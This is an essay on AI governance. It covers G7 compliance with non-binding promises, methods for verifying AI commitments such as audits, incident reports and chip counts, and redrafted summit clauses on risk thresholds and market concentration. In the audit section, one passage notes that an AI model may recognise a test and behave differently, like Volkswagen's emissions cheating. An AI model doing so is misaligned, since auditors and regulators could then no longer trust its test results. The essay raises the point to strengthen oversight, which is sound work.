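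On 12 June the same administration had ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice, according to Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. No summit text gives anyone comparable power to stop a model. But the order also cut off users in countries that had no say in it, and Bitter describes how it made other G7 members more concerned about depending on the United States. Strong enforcement by one government can therefore make other governments more worried about the concentration of AI capability.

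These laws bind companies, but they do not oblige any government to keep a promise it made to other governments, such as the plan to develop risk thresholds.

### How often governments keep non-binding promises

The G7 has made non-binding promises since long before the AI summits began. The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars, students and professionals based at the University of Toronto, has published a report on members' compliance every year since 1996. Its analysts choose some of the promises from a summit and look for public evidence that each member has acted on them. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or doing the opposite.

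The group then converts the average to a percentage, so that −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives an average of +0.61, or 80%, for the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. The four previous summits with final scores averaged between 90% and 96%. Among the members, the EU scored highest for Kananaskis, at 95%, and Japan lowest, at 65%.

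The 80% figure includes half marks for partial compliance, so it is higher than the share of promises that governments fully kept. Of the report's 160 individual scores, which cover eight members and 20 promises, 106 are for full compliance, 45 for partial compliance and 9 for failure. Members fully kept their promises in about two-thirds of cases and failed outright in only 6%.

The analysts assessed 20 of the 148 promises made in Kananaskis. The previous year's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) covered 20 of 469. The selections cover the main subjects of each summit but aren't random, so the results may not hold for the other promises.

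Kirton (2025) reports in *G7 AI Governance* that average compliance with G7 promises on AI has been 92% since 2018, compared with 78% for all subjects over the G7's history. He concludes that G7 governments do at home what their leaders promise together. Only four of the 57 promises on AI that leaders made between 2018 and 2024 were assessed, which is weak evidence for that conclusion. Some of the four were also very easy to keep. For example, the 2019 promise to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" scored 100%.

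The wider record on digital subjects is a better guide, since it covers 22 promises. Compliance with them averaged 74%, according to the G7 Research Group's *G7 France* (2026).

Compliance seems to depend heavily on what a promise demands. Dobson (2026), in *G7 France*, found that high compliance on development consistently came from low-cost actions that leaders directly controlled. In the Kananaskis report, every member got full marks for promoting investment in quantum technology. No member fully complied with a promise to develop a joint roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with criteria that would set "a minimum threshold" for the market. That promise had the lowest score, 31%.

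The minerals promise is the most similar on the list to the Seoul threshold plan. In both, governments undertook to develop a new common standard with industry and other groups, a task no government could finish alone. The minerals case fits what happened after Seoul, but one case can't show that such promises usually fail. On the G7's scale, the Seoul ministers would probably have received half marks, because officials had consulted experts and held discussions before the deadline.

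Deadlines may do little to improve compliance. The G7 Research Group reports that G7 climate promises with a deadline of one or more years averaged 76% compliance, compared with 74% for all climate promises. Compliance was about 10% higher in years when environment ministers met. The meetings may have pushed officials to act, or ministers may have met in years when governments cared more about the climate. If the meetings raised compliance, a yearly meeting of AI ministers could do more than another deadline in a declaration, although a deadline would still make a failure easier to prove.

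High scores also don't show that a summit caused the action. A government that already planned to fund quantum research still gets full marks on a promise to fund it. The G7's eight members have large civil services and have worked together for decades, so the New Delhi declaration's 90 countries can't be expected to do as well.

The method could be applied to the AI summits at little cost, because the G7 Research Group relies on volunteers and public information. The group may also assess more substantial AI promises in its next reports. Bitter reports that at the Évian summit in June 2026, G7 leaders agreed on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. To check compliance, an analyst would first have to define "impartial".

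### Ways to verify a promise

Many government promises need no special verification. If ministers promise to publish a threshold by a certain date, anyone can check whether they did. Promises about AI models are harder to check because companies hold most of the evidence.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | Missing answers and changes from earlier reports | False statements and problems the company hasn't noticed |
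| Outside audits | Skipped procedures, weak tests and false claims | Anything the auditor has no access to |
| Incident reports | Failures that tests did not predict | Incidents that nobody noticed or that someone concealed |
| Counts of chips and data centres | Undeclared capacity for large training runs | What the chips are doing, and small dangerous models |

Self-reports require few resources and give auditors specific claims to check. They work best when they require factual details. Anyone can answer yes to "Do you test for biological risks?", so a better question is "On what date did you test this model, who did the testing, and what did it score?", which is harder to answer vaguely.

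The reliability of an outside audit depends on the auditor's independence and access. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly in its accounts probably did not exist. A leading accounting firm had approved its books for years. AI auditors whom developers choose and pay could be under similar pressure to please their clients. A government could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on the industry.

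Auditors also have to watch for behaviour that changes during tests. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. American researchers had found the difference by measuring emissions on the road. An AI model may detect a test and behave differently even if nobody programmed it to, so auditors need records of its behaviour in ordinary use as well as test scores.

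Incident reports are the best source on failures that nobody thought to test for, but the number of reports is easy to misread. A company that reports 40 incidents a year may be safer than one that reports none, because it may be looking harder. Aviation regulators encourage honesty by protecting people who report. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. AI laws could offer companies similar leniency for prompt reports and punish late ones. Reports would still come too late to prevent the first serious accident of each kind.

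Governments can estimate the number of chips and data centres from sales records, electricity use and satellite images, without a developer's help. The number of chips limits how large a model someone could have trained. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁸ a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days. If the centre opened three months ago, its owner cannot have completed such a run there.

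But the same centre could train a small specialised model, such as one that uses 5 × 10²⁴ operations, in about two weeks. An inspector who only counts chips also can't tell whether the chips are being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Nuclear arms control had a similar limitation in the 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to count each other's missile silos but couldn't see how many warheads each missile carried.

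In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check developers' accounts of how they trained their models. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and an inspector could later repeat small parts of the training to check whether the developer's account was true. This would require chip makers to cooperate, and inspectors would first have to find the chips, including smuggled ones.

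The methods work better together. For example, a company might announce that it has stopped training a model because its safeguards are inadequate, as it promised to do in Seoul. That announcement is a self-report. Electricity records could show that the data centre is still running at full power, but the company might be using it for something else. An auditor with access to the computer logs could tell whether the training had stopped. If the company had moved the training to another site and hidden the logs, it might take a whistleblower to reveal it.

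### Redrafting the Seoul plan on thresholds

The Seoul ministers made nobody responsible for writing their threshold proposals or for reporting on whether they existed. A checkable version for the Geneva summit could read:

> By 31 March 2028, each endorsing government will publish the thresholds at which a frontier model would pose a severe risk without further safeguards, covering chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human oversight. It will also name the tests it would use and state what it requires of a developer whose model reaches a threshold. A government may adopt another government's thresholds. By 30 June 2028, the OECD will publish a list of the governments that have met this commitment and a comparison of their thresholds.

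Each government would have to publish its own thresholds, so none could use a stalled negotiation as an excuse for not setting them. Readers could then see how much the thresholds differed. For instance, one government might consider a model too dangerous if it doubled the share of untrained people who could plan a biological attack, while another might accept anything below a tenfold increase. Governments could agree on a common figure later. They would keep the test questions secret to avoid helping attackers.

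The redraft would not guarantee good thresholds, because a government could meet the deadline by setting one so high that no model would ever reach it. Other governments and researchers could at least see this and object.

A declaration with this clause would probably lose a lot of support. The word "requires" commits governments to having rules for developers, which the current American administration would be very unlikely to accept. Replacing it with "expects" might keep a few more signatures, but would leave developers free to ignore the thresholds. Governments without testers could copy another country's thresholds, though some would see this as taking orders from richer states.

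The choice of checker would also drive some governments away. China and India are not members of the OECD and might not want it to judge them. They might prefer the UN's scientific panel, but the United States voted against appointing its members, and the panel is not supposed to prescribe policy. The redraft would probably attract a group closer to the ten countries and the EU that endorsed the leaders' declaration in Seoul than to the 27 that endorsed the ministers' statement. Without the United States, the group would have direct authority over few frontier developers. Its members could still influence the others by applying the thresholds to models sold in their markets, as the EU can already do under its own law.

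### Redrafting the Paris words on market concentration

To make "avoiding market concentration" checkable, governments would have to choose a market and a limit. Competition authorities' standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. Ten equal companies give 10 × 10² = 1,000. Three companies with 50%, 30% and 20% give 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

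Governments could use the index as a trigger:

> By 31 December 2027, and every year after that, the competition authority of each endorsing country or regional union will publish the index for the sale of AI chips and of AI computing services in its territory. If either figure is above 1,800, the authority will publish within twelve months what it intends to do about it or why it intends to do nothing. The OECD will report each year which authorities have met these deadlines.

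Governments would have to measure concentration and explain their response in public, but they would not promise to break up any company or lower the index. A firmer clause could require the index to fall, but most countries could not achieve that because the chips and the main cloud services come from foreign companies. An authority in Chile cannot break up an American chip maker, though it could object to a contract that prevents local customers from changing suppliers.

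The redraft would also not cover most kinds of capability concentration. For example, a laboratory that never sells its best model has no market share to report. To cover some of these, governments could also publish how much compute the five largest owners hold in their territory. This would be more controversial, because it could reveal information about military or intelligence facilities unless governments excluded them.

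Some of the countries that signed the Paris Statement would drop out. Governments trying to build up a national AI company may not want an official report on its market share, and small signatories such as the Vatican may think the work is not worth it. The EU's 27 member states, all of which signed, could probably accept the clause most easily, since the European Commission can already demand such figures from companies and could report on behalf of all 27. The United States would almost certainly refuse, and most of the companies concerned are American. But it did not sign the vague version either, so making the clause precise would not lose a US signature.
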